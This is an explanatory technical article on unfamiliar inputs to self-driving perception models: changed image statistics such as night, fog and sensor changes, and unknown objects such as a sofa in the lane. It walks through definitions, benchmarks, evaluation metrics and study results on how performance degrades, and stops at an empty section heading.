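# Unfamiliar inputs in vehicle perception: changed image statistics and unknown objects

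## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and the two kinds

A perception model is the trained part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as labelled pixels or boxes around objects. It can be expected to be accurate on inputs that resemble its training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is improbable under the distribution of that data. There are two kinds: either the whole image looks unlike the training images but its contents are ordinary, or an ordinary-looking image contains an object for which the model has no class.

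A model that labels a city street correctly every afternoon can receive two kinds of unfamiliar input from that street. At eleven at night, the road, the parked cars and the people on the pavement still belong to classes from the training data, but the image is dark and grainy, and headlights wash out parts of it, so almost every pixel value is unusual. On another afternoon, in good light, a sofa lies in the lane. Nearly all of the image matches the training data except the sofa, which has no entry in the class list.

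The night street is an example of low-level shift, where the statistics of the sensor data change but the classes in the scene stay the same. The sofa is an example of high-level novelty, where the scene contains an object or class that is not in the training labels. Machine-learning papers usually call low-level shift "covariate shift" and high-level novelty "semantic shift".

### What goes in and what comes out

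A camera image enters the model as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In semantic segmentation, the model gives every pixel one class from a fixed list, such as road, car or person. For each pixel, it computes one score per class, uses a function called softmax to convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and picks the class with the largest number. An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes a baseline run on street images that follows the classic sequence, in which one program proposes candidate regions, the network gives each region a score per class, and a filter removes low-scoring regions and near-duplicates. Models for LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, take in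 a cloud of points and usually return three-dimensional boxes.

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so it has to label the sofa as one of the classes it knows, perhaps road or car. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) singles out this per-pixel labelling as a particular problem with unknown objects. A detector can also mislabel the sofa, or it can fail to draw a box around it.

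The class list is fixed because the last layer of the network has one output per class, and training adjusts those outputs to match labels that people drew. Adding a class later requires new labels and new training. The softmax values for the listed classes add up to one, which leaves nothing for "none of these". In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) therefore warn against reading a softmax value as the probability of a correct answer, because it assumes the list is complete. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, call this the closed-set assumption and note that models built on it often give wrong answers with high confidence when an object is not on the list.

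The training distribution is fixed in a similar way. Statisticians treat a training set as a sample from a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is the sensor data and y the label. Training looks for the model f with the lowest average error on the sample:

R(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of samples, and the loss L measures how wrong an answer is. As Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a low average error on the sample carries over to new data if the new data are drawn independently from the same distribution. This procedure depends on that condition, which nobody can guarantee on a public road.

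### Cityscapes, the usual training set

Research on camera segmentation mostly defines "familiar" by a single dataset. For Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues drove a camera car through 50 cities, mostly in Germany and the rest in neighbouring countries, over several months in spring, summer and autumn. They deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. They chose 5,000 images from 27 of the cities for fine labelling, which took more than an hour and a half per image. Another 20,000 images, from the other 23 cities, received rough outlines in under seven minutes each. The finely labelled images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, with no city in more than one group.

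A domain is a set of recording conditions with its own image statistics. Conditions vary slightly within Cityscapes, which is often treated as a single domain. A network that Cordts and colleagues trained on the validation images scored 3.8 percentage points higher on test images from the end of the year than on the whole test set. They suspect the softer light of cloudy autumn days caused the difference.

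The labels have gaps too. Annotators used 30 classes, but the benchmark drops the rarest, including caravan and trailer. That leaves 19, among them road, building, sky, person, rider and bicycle. Anything that fits no class is labeled "void", which includes animals, luggage, chairs, tables and movable bins. A sofa would also be void. In their own training runs, Cordts and colleagues excluded void pixels from the gradient, the signal used to change the network's weights. So the training images for a Cityscapes model may well have included a dog or a suitcase, but the model's weights were never corrected for how it classified those pixels.

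Cityscapes is ten years old and still the reference dataset. Delić and colleagues, writing in September 2026, train on its 19 classes before they test on unknown objects. Their method builds on DINOv3, a vision foundation model (a large image model pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks), and they train only small added components on Cityscapes. The pretraining images very probably include sofas, which are not among the 19 classes. "Familiar" therefore refers to the Cityscapes images and labels, and no longer to every image the network has processed.

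### The formal split

The clearest definitions for a single input come from Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. "Corner case" is the industry's term for a rare or difficult driving situation. They start from the empirical distribution P of all sensor data and labels that were available in training, and call a new input x with true label y a corner case when P(x, y) is close to zero. That can come about in two ways:

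- Low-level shift: P(x) ≈ 0 and P(y) > 0.
- High-level novelty: P(y) ≈ 0 and P(x_part) ≈ 0, while P(x) > 0.

x_part is the region of the image that contains the new object. For the night street, P(x) is close to zero because the training set has no images like it, and P(y) is well above zero because road, car and person are all on the label list. For the sofa, neither the label nor the patch of image the sofa covers has support in the training data, though the rest of the image is ordinary. Some inputs fit both descriptions, such as a sofa in the lane at night.

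P(x) in these formulas has to be read as a density, a measure of how closely the training images cluster around x, because no photograph repeats pixel for pixel. The formula for novelty is also awkward when read literally, because a whole image containing a sofa can't be more probable than the patch that shows the sofa. Schmidt and colleagues explain in their prose that they mean the global appearance stays consistent with the training data while a limited region does not. The formulas also don't give a number for "close to zero", so light fog, which is hard to tell from clear weather, doesn't clearly fall on either side of the threshold.

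Unknown objects tend to affect only part of the image, but the size of that part varies widely. In RoadAnomaly21, a test set of 100 street images from *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), the unknown objects cover between 0.5% and 40% of the picture.

Tamang and colleagues define the two kinds differently, using the conditional probability P(y|x), the probability of a label given the input. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes between training and use while P(y|x) stays the same. Under semantic shift, P(y|x) changes, whether or not P(x) does. Their example of covariate shift is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, which is still a dog. Their example of semantic shift is a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Both sets of definitions classify the night street and the sofa the same way. Those of Tamang and colleagues compare two whole distributions, so they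 suit a developer who wants to know whether this winter's recordings differ from last summer's. The definitions by Schmidt and colleagues are easier to apply in a vehicle, which has to assess individual frames.

Researchers agree less on objects near the border of a class. Chan and colleagues count an object as an anomaly only if it fits none of the class definitions in the training data, so a car in a new colour does not qualify. Schmidt and colleagues also include unknown variants of known categories. Shoeb and colleagues note that OOD has no universally accepted definition. They use "anomaly" for rare members of a known class, such as an atypical vehicle, and reserve "OOD" for entirely unknown categories. These differences affect how datasets can be used. LostAndFound, an older dataset of lost cargo and other obstacles on German streets, counted children and bicycles as anomalies although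 both appear in Cityscapes, so Chan and colleagues had to remove them before using the dataset. They also found no sharp line between cars, vans and rickshaws. Cityscapes has some odd rules too. It labels a person on a horse as a "rider" and animals as void.

All these definitions make unfamiliarity a relation between an input and a dataset. Night streets are no longer OOD once the training set includes labelled night images, and the same is true of sofas. Schmidt and colleagues regard adding such data as the way to resolve a corner case, either by collecting the missing samples or by creating them artificially from existing images. However, a test object that accidentally ends up in the training data can no longer be used to test for novelty. Including an object in the training data also doesn't guarantee good performance on it. A handful of labelled sofas makes P(y) greater than zero but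 may still be far too few for the model to recognise the next one.

### The older five levels

Before this statistical definition, researchers sorted corner cases by example. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) arranges them on five levels, roughly by how hard they are to detect. Schmidt and colleagues translate the levels into their own terms.

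| Level | Examples from Breitenstein and colleagues | Kind, following Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Dead pixels, a leaf on the windscreen, glare at the end of a tunnel | Low-level shift |
| Domain | Heavy snow, traffic on the left in Great Britain, countryside for a model trained in cities | Low-level shift |
| Object | A bear in a residential street | High-level novelty |
| Scene | A fallen tree on the road, a demonstration, a traffic jam | High-level novelty for some models, no corner case for others |
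| Scenario | An unfamiliar but open railway crossing, overtaking a cyclist, a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer | Either kind, or neither |

The size of the affected area does not determine which kind of unfamiliar input it is. A leaf on the windscreen covers a small patch of the image, like the sofa, but it is a low-level shift because the classes in the street behind it are unchanged.

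The scene level, which covers known objects in an unusual place or number, is harder to classify. If a model relies on location, for instance because vegetation in its training images always stood beside the road, a tree lying across the lane affects it like an unknown object. Schmidt and colleagues write that the tree is not a corner case for a model that ignores location. This conflicts with a definition that is supposed to depend on data alone, because whether the tree is a corner case depends on how the model works. Their objection to sorting by example is still fair. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, but the BMW and Daimler systems that drive without constant human supervision operate only in traffic jams. An empty motorway would be a more unusual input for a model trained on jams.

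Some scenario-level cases fit neither kind. Suppose a child is hidden behind a parked car. In the last frame before the child steps out, every pixel is ordinary and every visible object belongs to a known class. In the next frame the child is visible, and "person" is also a known class. Both P(x) and P(y) are above zero throughout, so a monitor, a component that checks during driving whether the perception model's input or output can be trusted, has nothing unfamiliar to detect. The danger comes from what the camera could not capture. Schmidt and colleagues call these observability corner cases and say that the missing information has to come from earlier frames or from prior knowledge, such as a rule to slow down beside parked cars. Unfamiliarity and danger overlap, but neither is a good measure of the other. Overtaking a cyclist appears many times in the training data and can still end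 in a collision, while the open railway crossing is new to the model but harmless.

The five levels describe camera images. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces a later table by Heidecker and colleagues that adds LiDAR and radar and separates hardware faults from physical effects. Its LiDAR examples include a broken mirror inside the scanner, a dust cloud that registers as an object, and black cars that disappear from the measurement. A black car is an ordinary input for a camera, so whether an input is familiar depends on the sensor as well as on what is on the street.

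### Sensor values and operating conditions

Safety engineers usually describe a vehicle's surroundings in words. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. The standard definition, from the engineering body SAE, includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as whether certain kinds of traffic or road are present.

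Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the ODD distribution from the sensor data distribution. The ODD distribution covers things people can name, such as weather, road features and traffic participants. The sensor data distribution covers pixel values or LiDAR points, and each sensor has its own. A camera and a LiDAR on the same roof therefore share one ODD distribution but have very different sensor data distributions.

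Image statistics and the objects in a scene can change independently. A new camera, an ageing sensor or different image processing alters the pixel values even if the street stays the same. A change in the world can add an object nobody planned for. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of the electric scooter, which is missing from many detection datasets, so a detector would generally class its rider as a pedestrian. The Cityscapes definition of "rider" does include scooters, along with skateboards and wheelchairs, so the label applies even if the dataset doesn't cover how the newer vehicles look.

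Checking the ODD therefore cannot show that an image is familiar. The sofa may lie on an approved road, at an approved hour, in fine weather. Conversely, a vehicle one street beyond its approved area has left its ODD but may receive entirely ordinary images. Adding detail to the ODD would not solve this. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, the combinations become practically infinite once a description approaches the level of pixels, so any ODD that people can write down stays coarse. It can still guide where and when to collect data.

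### How researchers measure success

The standard measure of how well a segmentation model handles the classes it was trained on is intersection over union, IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN). For the class "car", TP is the number of pixels correctly labelled car, FP is the number wrongly labelled car, and FN is the number of car pixels the model missed. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average IoU over the classes.

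All the measures can be illustrated with an image of 10,020 pixels, of which 10,000 belong to known classes and 20 to a sofa. Suppose 1,000 pixels are car, and the model labels 1,000 pixels as car and gets 900 of them right. The IoU for car is 900 / (900 + 100 + 100), about 82%. For comparison, the best baseline in the Cityscapes paper of 2016 reached an mIoU of 67.1%, and a network that Shoeb and colleagues built in 2025 reached 83%. The Cityscapes score excludes void pixels, such as those of the sofa, so labelling the sofa as road does not lower a model's score.

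Detecting the sofa requires an anomaly score, which is higher the less a pixel, region or image looks like the training data. Scores above a threshold trigger alarms. Suppose that 500 familiar pixels, perhaps in glare or deep shadow, score higher than all 20 sofa pixels, and the remaining 9,500 familiar pixels score lower.

FPR95 is the share of familiar samples wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. A threshold that catches 19 of the 20 sofa pixels also flags the 500 familiar pixels that score higher, so FPR95 is 500 / 10,000, or 5%. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar sample scores higher than a random familiar one, and random scoring gives 50%. Each sofa pixel scores higher than 9,500 of the 10,000 familiar pixels, so AUROC is 95%.

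Precision, the share of flagged pixels that really are unfamiliar, is only 19 / 519 at that threshold, or under 4%, although both numbers look respectable. Average precision (AP) is the average of the precision as the threshold falls and more of the unfamiliar pixels are caught. It corresponds to the area under the precision-recall curve, where recall is the share of unfamiliar pixels caught, so papers also call it AUPRC. Here AP is about 2%, compared with 100% for a perfect score and about 0.2% for random scores.

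The gap arises because AUROC and FPR95 compare the 500 false alarms with 10,000 familiar pixels, while precision compares them with a handful of correctly flagged pixels. Shoeb and colleagues therefore prefer AUPRC to AUROC when unknown pixels are rare, as they are on the road. Obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels in RoadObstacle21, a set of 327 images by Chan and colleagues with objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps on the road. The corresponding share in RoadAnomaly21 is nearly 14%. Random scores would reach a much higher AP on RoadAnomaly21, so AP values from the two sets are not comparable.

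No single measure is enough to judge a method. When Shoeb and colleagues compared sixteen methods on a cleaned version of LostAndFound, one called LR had the second-best AUPRC, 83.7%, but an FPR95 of 100%. This happens when most unknown pixels score very high but more than one in twenty score at the very bottom, so a threshold low enough to catch 95% of them flags the entire image.

Counting pixels also favours large objects. If an image contains a sofa of 380 pixels and a brick of 20, a method that finds the whole sofa but misses the brick entirely has caught 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, and its FPR95 can be a perfect 0%. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) follows Chan and colleagues in adding measures for each connected region. These measure how well the predictions cover each true object and how much of each predicted region lies on one, and an F1 score combines hits, misses and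 false alarms. *OoDIS* (2024), a benchmark that merges three of the existing test sets, adds boxes around the unknown objects so that detectors can also be compared.

At an FPR95 of 5%, a detector would wrongly flag as unknown about 100,000 of the roughly two million pixels in a Cityscapes frame of ordinary street. The threshold used for FPR95 also comes from test images in which people have already marked the unknown objects. Developers have no such marks for the scenes a vehicle will meet in traffic, so they must fix the threshold beforehand, without knowing what share of the unknown objects the detector will catch.

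## How changes in image statistics degrade perception

A trained network applies the same weights to every input. A low-level shift changes the numbers those weights multiply. The night street is a useful example for tracing this change through the layers.

### A night image, layer by layer

At night, little light reaches the camera sensor. The camera compensates with longer exposure, which adds blur, and amplification, which adds noise, but the image is still darker and has less contrast than by day. Street lamps tint whatever they light, often orange. Headlights push the pixels around them to their maximum value, which erases all detail there.

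The first layers of a convolutional network consist of small filters, which are grids of weights that slide over the image and compute a weighted sum at every position. Many filters become edge detectors during training, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so their output is roughly the difference in brightness between the two sides. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and by day the dark flank of a car measures 0.3 and the road beside it 0.6. The filter outputs 0.3. With a fifth of the light, the values are 0.06 and 0.12, and the output is 0.06. If the network then subtracts an offset of 0.1, which suited daytime images, it no longer detects the edge. A lower offset may not help, because sensor noise at night can be as large as the edge. Coloured light causes a different problem, because a filter that subtracts blue from red responds to everything under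 an orange lamp.

Later layers combine edges into contours, and contours into wheels, windows or legs. If a car's roofline is missing and a headlight's halo adds a false edge, these layers receive combinations of features that rarely or never occurred in training. As a result, the network may classify a person in a dark coat in front of a hedge as vegetation, and an unlit stretch of pavement as road.

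Night also affects the colour channels less uniformly than bad weather does. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) took the difference between clear and degraded images and measured how similar it was across the channels. The correlation was above 0.8 for fog, rain and snow but only about 0.5 for night. Fog washes out red, green and blue more or less together, while artificial light alters each of them differently, so a simple correction for all three colours helps less at night.

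### Normalisation with daytime statistics

Many convolutional networks contain a step called batch normalisation, which keeps the values in each channel within a steady range. A channel is the map of outputs that one filter produces across the image. During training, the step takes the channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ over a batch of images and computes

z = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where γ is a learned scale and β a learned offset. On the road there is no batch, so the network normally uses running averages of μ and σ that it stored during training. Those averages describe the training domain.

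A channel might have a stored mean of 0.5, a stored standard deviation of 0.2, a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. On training images, z then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the ReLU that follows sets negative values to zero and passes roughly half of all values unchanged. If the same channel has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.08 on a night image, z has a mean of (0.15 − 0.5)/0.2 = −1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. The ReLU still passes only values of x above 0.5, which is almost 4.4 night-time standard deviations above the night-time mean. If the values follow a bell curve, about six in a million pass. In a real street a few more probably would, mostly around lamps and headlights, but the channel no longer carries information about the rest of the scene.

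Not every channel is affected this badly. A learned offset of 1 would raise the mean to −0.75, and some channels shift upwards instead and pass too much. But deeper layers have their own stored averages, so they apply a second daytime correction to values that the first has already distorted. Some adaptation methods normalise with the night-time mean and standard deviation instead, which brings the average of z back to zero.

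Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, computes the mean and standard deviation from the current input instead of using stored averages, usually over all the features at one position in the image. Suppose four features have the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 by day, and darkness reduces each to 30%. Their mean falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and their standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.067, but the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 in both cases. Layer normalisation therefore removes the effect of uniform dimming. It doesn't remove noise, because dividing by a smaller standard deviation enlarges the noise along with the signal. It also doesn't remove the effect of coloured light, which raises some features relative to others.

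*Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) provides some experimental support for this. It compared three networks on cut-out images of street objects under rain, fog, snow and other shifts. ConvNeXt-Tiny, which uses layer normalisation, was more robust than ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation. ConvNeXt also has larger filters, a different activation function and fewer normalisation steps, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from the type of normalisation.

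### Day to night

BDD100K is a set of 100,000 driving images from the United States with tags for weather and time of day. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Xu (2025) used it to train YOLOv5s, a small and fast object detector, on five sets of 40,000 images with different shares of night images. Xu then tested all five detectors on the same set of night images. The measure was mAP@0.5, which is average precision averaged over the classes, where a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

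| Night images among the 40,000 | mAP@0.5 | mAP@0.5 with synthetic night images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 37.9% |
| 5,000 | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| 10,000 | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| 15,000 | 44.1% | 45.4% |
| 20,000 | 45.5% | 45.7% |

Night images are harder for any detector, and they are also unfamiliar to a detector trained only on daytime images. This design isolates the effect of unfamiliarity because the test images and the number of training images stay constant. Training without night images lowers the score by 13.7 points, and including the first 5,000 night images recovers 10.1 of them. Xu gives no daytime score, so these results don't show how much darkness itself lowers performance.

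The last column shows the results of Xu's remedy, which used CycleGAN to turn daytime images into night-time ones. CycleGAN is a network that translates images from one style to another without matched pairs. The cars stay in the same places, so the daytime boxes can be reused without new labelling. The gain is 6.1 points for the detector trained without real night images and 0.2 points for the one trained with 20,000. Xu used a single random seed throughout, so the 0.2-point gain could easily be chance.

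The synthetic images helped the detector less than 5,000 labelled real night images did, and CycleGAN still needed 4,386 unlabelled real night images to produce them. Some of the synthetic images had green noise in the sky. Xu also ran a statistical test for a difference between the training images and the night images. Adding the synthetic images to the training set raised the p-value from 0.03 to 0.15, which weakens the evidence of a difference but does not show that the two sets match.

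### Naming objects and locating them

In one test on BDD100K, however, accuracy did not fall on images from outside daytime. While building WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, researchers tried a simpler task on this dataset. For each of nine categories, such as bicycles, cars and pedestrians, a classifier had to decide whether an image contained any. It was right 87.1% of the time on ordinary validation images and 89.7% on images from outside daytime. A change of place also made little difference, as a classifier trained on New York images scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California.

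WILDS suggests that the task explains the night result. Tail lights are enough to show that an image contains a car, but an accurate box requires the car's outline, which may not be visible in the dark. There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. About half of the classifier's training images came from outside daytime, so it is more like Xu's detector trained with 20,000 night images than the one trained with none. A classifier trained only on daytime images might do much worse. The score may also rise at night because fewer cyclists and pedestrians are out, which would make "no" the right answer more often.

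Diet and colleagues tested naming and locating separately on the same images. They cut single objects out of BDD100K, trained one network to name the object and another of the same design to draw its box, and then changed the conditions. These are the results for ConvNeXt-Tiny:

| Test images | Correct class | Overlap with the true box (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 94.8% | 0.858 |
| KITTI (Germany) | 96.5% | 0.832 |
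| Real snow and rain in Canada | 92.8% | 0.815 |
| BDD100K with simulated heavy fog | 83.0% | 0.784 |
| BDD100K with simulated heavy rain | 72.9% | 0.769 |

Bounding boxes became less accurate under every shift. Classification accuracy rose slightly on KITTI, and the smaller number of classes there does not fully explain the rise, because accuracy on only cars and pedestrians in BDD100K was 95.1%. This supports the idea that a shift can make an object's location less accurate while its class remains recognisable. Heavy rain, however, cut classification accuracy by more than 20 points. Diet and colleagues conclude that, across all three networks, the blurred outlines in heavy fog harmed the boxes more than heavy rain did, although ConvNeXt-Tiny's boxes were slightly worse in rain. Each of their images contains a single main object, enlarged to fill a good part of the frame, so the images do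 not test the hardest part of detection for a vehicle, which is finding the object first.

### Fog, rain and snow

Fog is the easiest kind of weather to write down. In the standard model, a pixel that shows an object at distance d has the value

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−kd)

where J is the value in clear air, A the brightness of the fog and k its density. At k = 0.02 per metre, 37% of the original contrast is left at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. A nearby car hardly changes, while a distant one fades into grey.

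Foggy Cityscapes adds synthetic fog of this kind to the Cityscapes images, leaving the streets and labels unchanged. Leta and colleagues report that the densest fog, k = 0.02, lowers the mIoU of two fast segmentation models built for clear weather. BiSeNetV2 drops from 69.1% to 54.2%, and DDRNet from 77.8% to 56.1%. DDRNet's lead shrinks from 8.7 points in clear air to 1.9 in fog, so clear-weather scores are a poor guide to choosing a model for fog.

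Most researchers studying real weather use ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), it contains 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night, recorded in Swiss cities, on motorways and in the countryside, and uses the 19 Cityscapes classes. *ICM* (2026), a paper on adapting models to bad weather, gives the split as 1,600 images for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing. ACDC also has clear-weather images.

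Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, trained a segmentation model called REIN, which adds small trainable parts to a large pretrained transformer. Their baseline learned from Cityscapes and the clear ACDC images only. A second version also received the real fog, rain, snow and night images. The mIoU on the ACDC validation images was as follows:

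| ACDC training images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 83.5% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 57.8% | 78.6% |
| All conditions | 85.5% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 62.1% | 78.8% |

Rain and snow barely change the baseline's score compared with clear weather, while night lowers it by more than 20 points. The baseline scores higher in fog than in clear weather, but the fog itself can't be the reason. The foggy images show different streets, probably with easier contents. The gap was even larger in a related detection test, where a detector that Shapiro and colleagues trained on all conditions had an average precision of 53.0% in fog and 32.3% in clear weather. They call the high fog scores unexpected. Comparisons between conditions in ACDC therefore reflect both the weather and differences in what was on the road.

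Comparing the two versions of REIN within a column avoids this, since the test images are the same. Training on images of the condition adds about 2 points in fog, 4 in rain and at night, and nearly 6 in snow. Even with real night images in training, the night score stays almost 17 points below the clear one. Differences between the scenes may again explain part of this gap, and more data might narrow it, since ACDC has only about 400 night images for training. But some of the gap is probably permanent, because training cannot recover detail the camera did not record.

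Night training data helped Xu's small detector much more than it helped the large pretrained model, which suggests that pretraining already covers some of the change in appearance. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies use different tasks and measures.

### Changing one condition at a time

Real recordings can't hold a street constant while the weather changes, but a simulator can get much closer. In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) used the driving simulator CARLA to generate 4,250 sequences in fixed conditions, spread evenly over combinations of weather, time of day and traffic. They trained one model per task on clear daytime sequences and tested it in other conditions. The figures for depth (the distance to each pixel) and optical flow (the movement of each pixel between frames) are errors, so lower is better.

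| Task, model and measure | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Dawn or dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, DRN-D, mIoU | 83.6% | 62.4% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 42.8% |
| Object detection, Faster R-CNN, mAP | 46.9% | 21.0% | 41.3% | 37.3% | 15.4% |
| Tracking, QDTrack, accuracy | 56.2% | 25.0% | 41.9% | 44.7% | 16.5% |
| Depth, AdaBins-UNet, logarithmic error | 9.6 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 19.7 | 27.9 |
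| Optical flow, RAFT, error in pixels | 2.26 | 2.60 | 2.43 | 4.17 | 8.85 |

Night is the worst condition for every task, but the order of the others depends on the task. Rain lowers the segmentation score by 29 points but the detection score by less than 6, whereas fog more than halves the detection score. Rain may affect segmentation more because reflections on a wet road cause large surfaces to be mislabeled but leave the outlines of cars intact. Developers therefore can't infer rain's effect on one task from its effect on another.

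Sun and colleagues compared their simulated results for detection and segmentation with results on real images from BDD100K. The methods ranked the same way on both, and the declines followed a similar pattern. But the simulated conditions are sometimes harsher, most clearly in the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For softmax confidence in segmentation, this error rose from 3.3% on clear days to 64.3% in rain in the simulator, while on BDD100K it was 9.6% on clear days and 7.7% in rain. At night, confidence was unreliable in both, with errors of 64.7% in the simulator and 48.6% on BDD100K.

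SHIFT also has 600 sequences in which conditions change during the drive, from day to night or from clear weather to rain, fog or cloud, and then back again. Most last 40 seconds, and others run ten or a hundred times as long. Most other driving datasets consist of short clips in steady conditions, which can show that a model fails at night but not when it begins to fail as the light fades. The decline may start early, since in the results for fixed conditions segmentation already loses 22.8 points at dawn or dusk, more than half of its loss at night.

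Sun and colleagues let a segmentation model update itself on unlabelled images as it ran, a method called test-time adaptation. The model became better at night but did not regain its original daytime accuracy when daylight returned. Separate day and night tests would not have revealed this loss. Slower transitions called for smaller updates.

### Another country

Data from a new country shows different buildings, road markings and vehicles, and is usually recorded with a different camera or LiDAR. Some vehicle types exist only in certain countries and may be missing from the class list. Perception can also degrade on familiar classes, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, found with cars.

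PointRCNN, a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes from LiDAR points, was trained on KITTI, which was recorded around Karlsruhe on clear days. It was then tested on the Waymo dataset from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. A predicted box counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box exceeded 0.7. For unobstructed cars within 30 metres, average precision was 11.9%, compared with 85.3% for the same detector trained on Waymo. When boxes were compared from above, ignoring height, the figures were 45.2% and 90.1%.

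Wang and colleagues trace most of this to the size of the cars. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup about five metres long, while in Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, at about four. A LiDAR usually hits only the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to infer where the far end is, and a detector trained in Germany places the far end of an American car too close. Small errors in size are enough to fail the test. A box that sits entirely inside the true one but is 12% too short in each dimension has an IoU of 0.88³ ≈ 0.68 in three dimensions, which counts as a miss, but 0.88² ≈ 0.77 from above, which counts as a hit. This would also explain why the three-dimensional score fell so much further.

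Two results make it unlikely that the link with car size is a coincidence, even though the datasets also use different sensors and Waymo, unlike KITTI, includes rain and night. A PointRCNN trained on the Lyft dataset, which was recorded in California with another set of LiDARs, scored 87.0% on Waymo in bird's-eye view, close to the detector trained on Waymo itself. When Wang and colleagues corrected for the average size of cars in the target country, three-dimensional average precision on the easy cases rose by as much as 41.4 points. They note that these averages might come from sales figures or vehicle registrations, without labelling any new scans.

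This case only loosely fits the definition of a low-level shift. The class is still "car", but a detector also outputs the dimensions of the box. The same few points on a rear bumper probably belong to a longer vehicle in Phoenix than in Karlsruhe, so the correct output for a given input has changed along with the inputs.

### Sensor, appearance and scene in LiDAR

A LiDAR supplies its own light, so nightfall affects it far less than it affects a camera, but it has other weaknesses. *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving* (Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2022) divides the shifts in LiDAR data into three components. Sensor shift comes from the device, for instance its number of beams or its position on the roof. Appearance shift means the same kinds of object look different, such as larger cars, bare trees in winter or a street in fog. Scene shift means the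 surroundings contain different objects, as when a vehicle leaves the city for a motorway without traffic lights. If the new surroundings contain something outside the class list, scene shift becomes high-level novelty.

To measure them, Sanchez and colleagues trained six segmentation models on SemanticKITTI, a labelled set of scans from a rotating 64-beam LiDAR. Four of them illustrate the range of results, given here as mIoU:

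| Test data | CENet | KPConv | SRUNet | Cylinder3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI | 58.8% | 58.3% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| SemanticKITTI with every second beam removed | 39.1% | 52.7% | 54.0% | 53.1% |
| PandaSet, rotating 64-beam LiDAR | 13.3% | 32.7% | 44.2% | 18.4% |
| PandaSet, forward-facing LiDAR | 4.9% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 6.5% |
| SemanticPOSS, a Chinese university campus | 27.9% | 39.1% | 45.3% | 41.9% |
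| nuScenes, 32-beam LiDAR | 5.0% | 46.7% | 42.7% | 32.7% |

Removing LiDAR beams changes only the sensor data. CENet, which first flattens the point cloud into an image, loses almost 20 points, while the other three models lose between 4 and 8. PandaSet allows a second test of sensor shift because it contains recordings of the same streets from two LiDARs. The forward-facing one covers only 60 degrees but reaches 150 metres, compared with about 50 metres in SemanticKITTI. SRUNet's score halves from one device to the other.

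The rotating PandaSet scanner and the one used for SemanticPOSS are similar to the training sensor, so Sanchez and colleagues attribute the losses there mainly to appearance and scene, without separating the two. The datasets also have different class lists, which had to be merged into coarser ones for each pair, so the scores in the lower rows are not strictly comparable with those in the first two. nuScenes combines all the shifts, and the ranking of models on it could not have been predicted from the other rankings. KPConv ranked first of the six models there, but fifth with half the beams and fourth on SemanticPOSS.

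All these models used only the positions of the points. A LiDAR also records reflectivity, the strength of the returning pulse, which helps to tell a painted sign from a wall. Reflectivity values vary with the device and even its firmware. Adding reflectivity raises Cylinder3D's score from 60.7% to 66.9% on SemanticKITTI but lowers it from 41.9% to 33.8% on SemanticPOSS, even though Sanchez and colleagues had rescaled the values to match. A developer who tested only on SemanticKITTI would keep reflectivity without noticing the loss on SemanticPOSS.

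## Detecting a change in image statistics while driving

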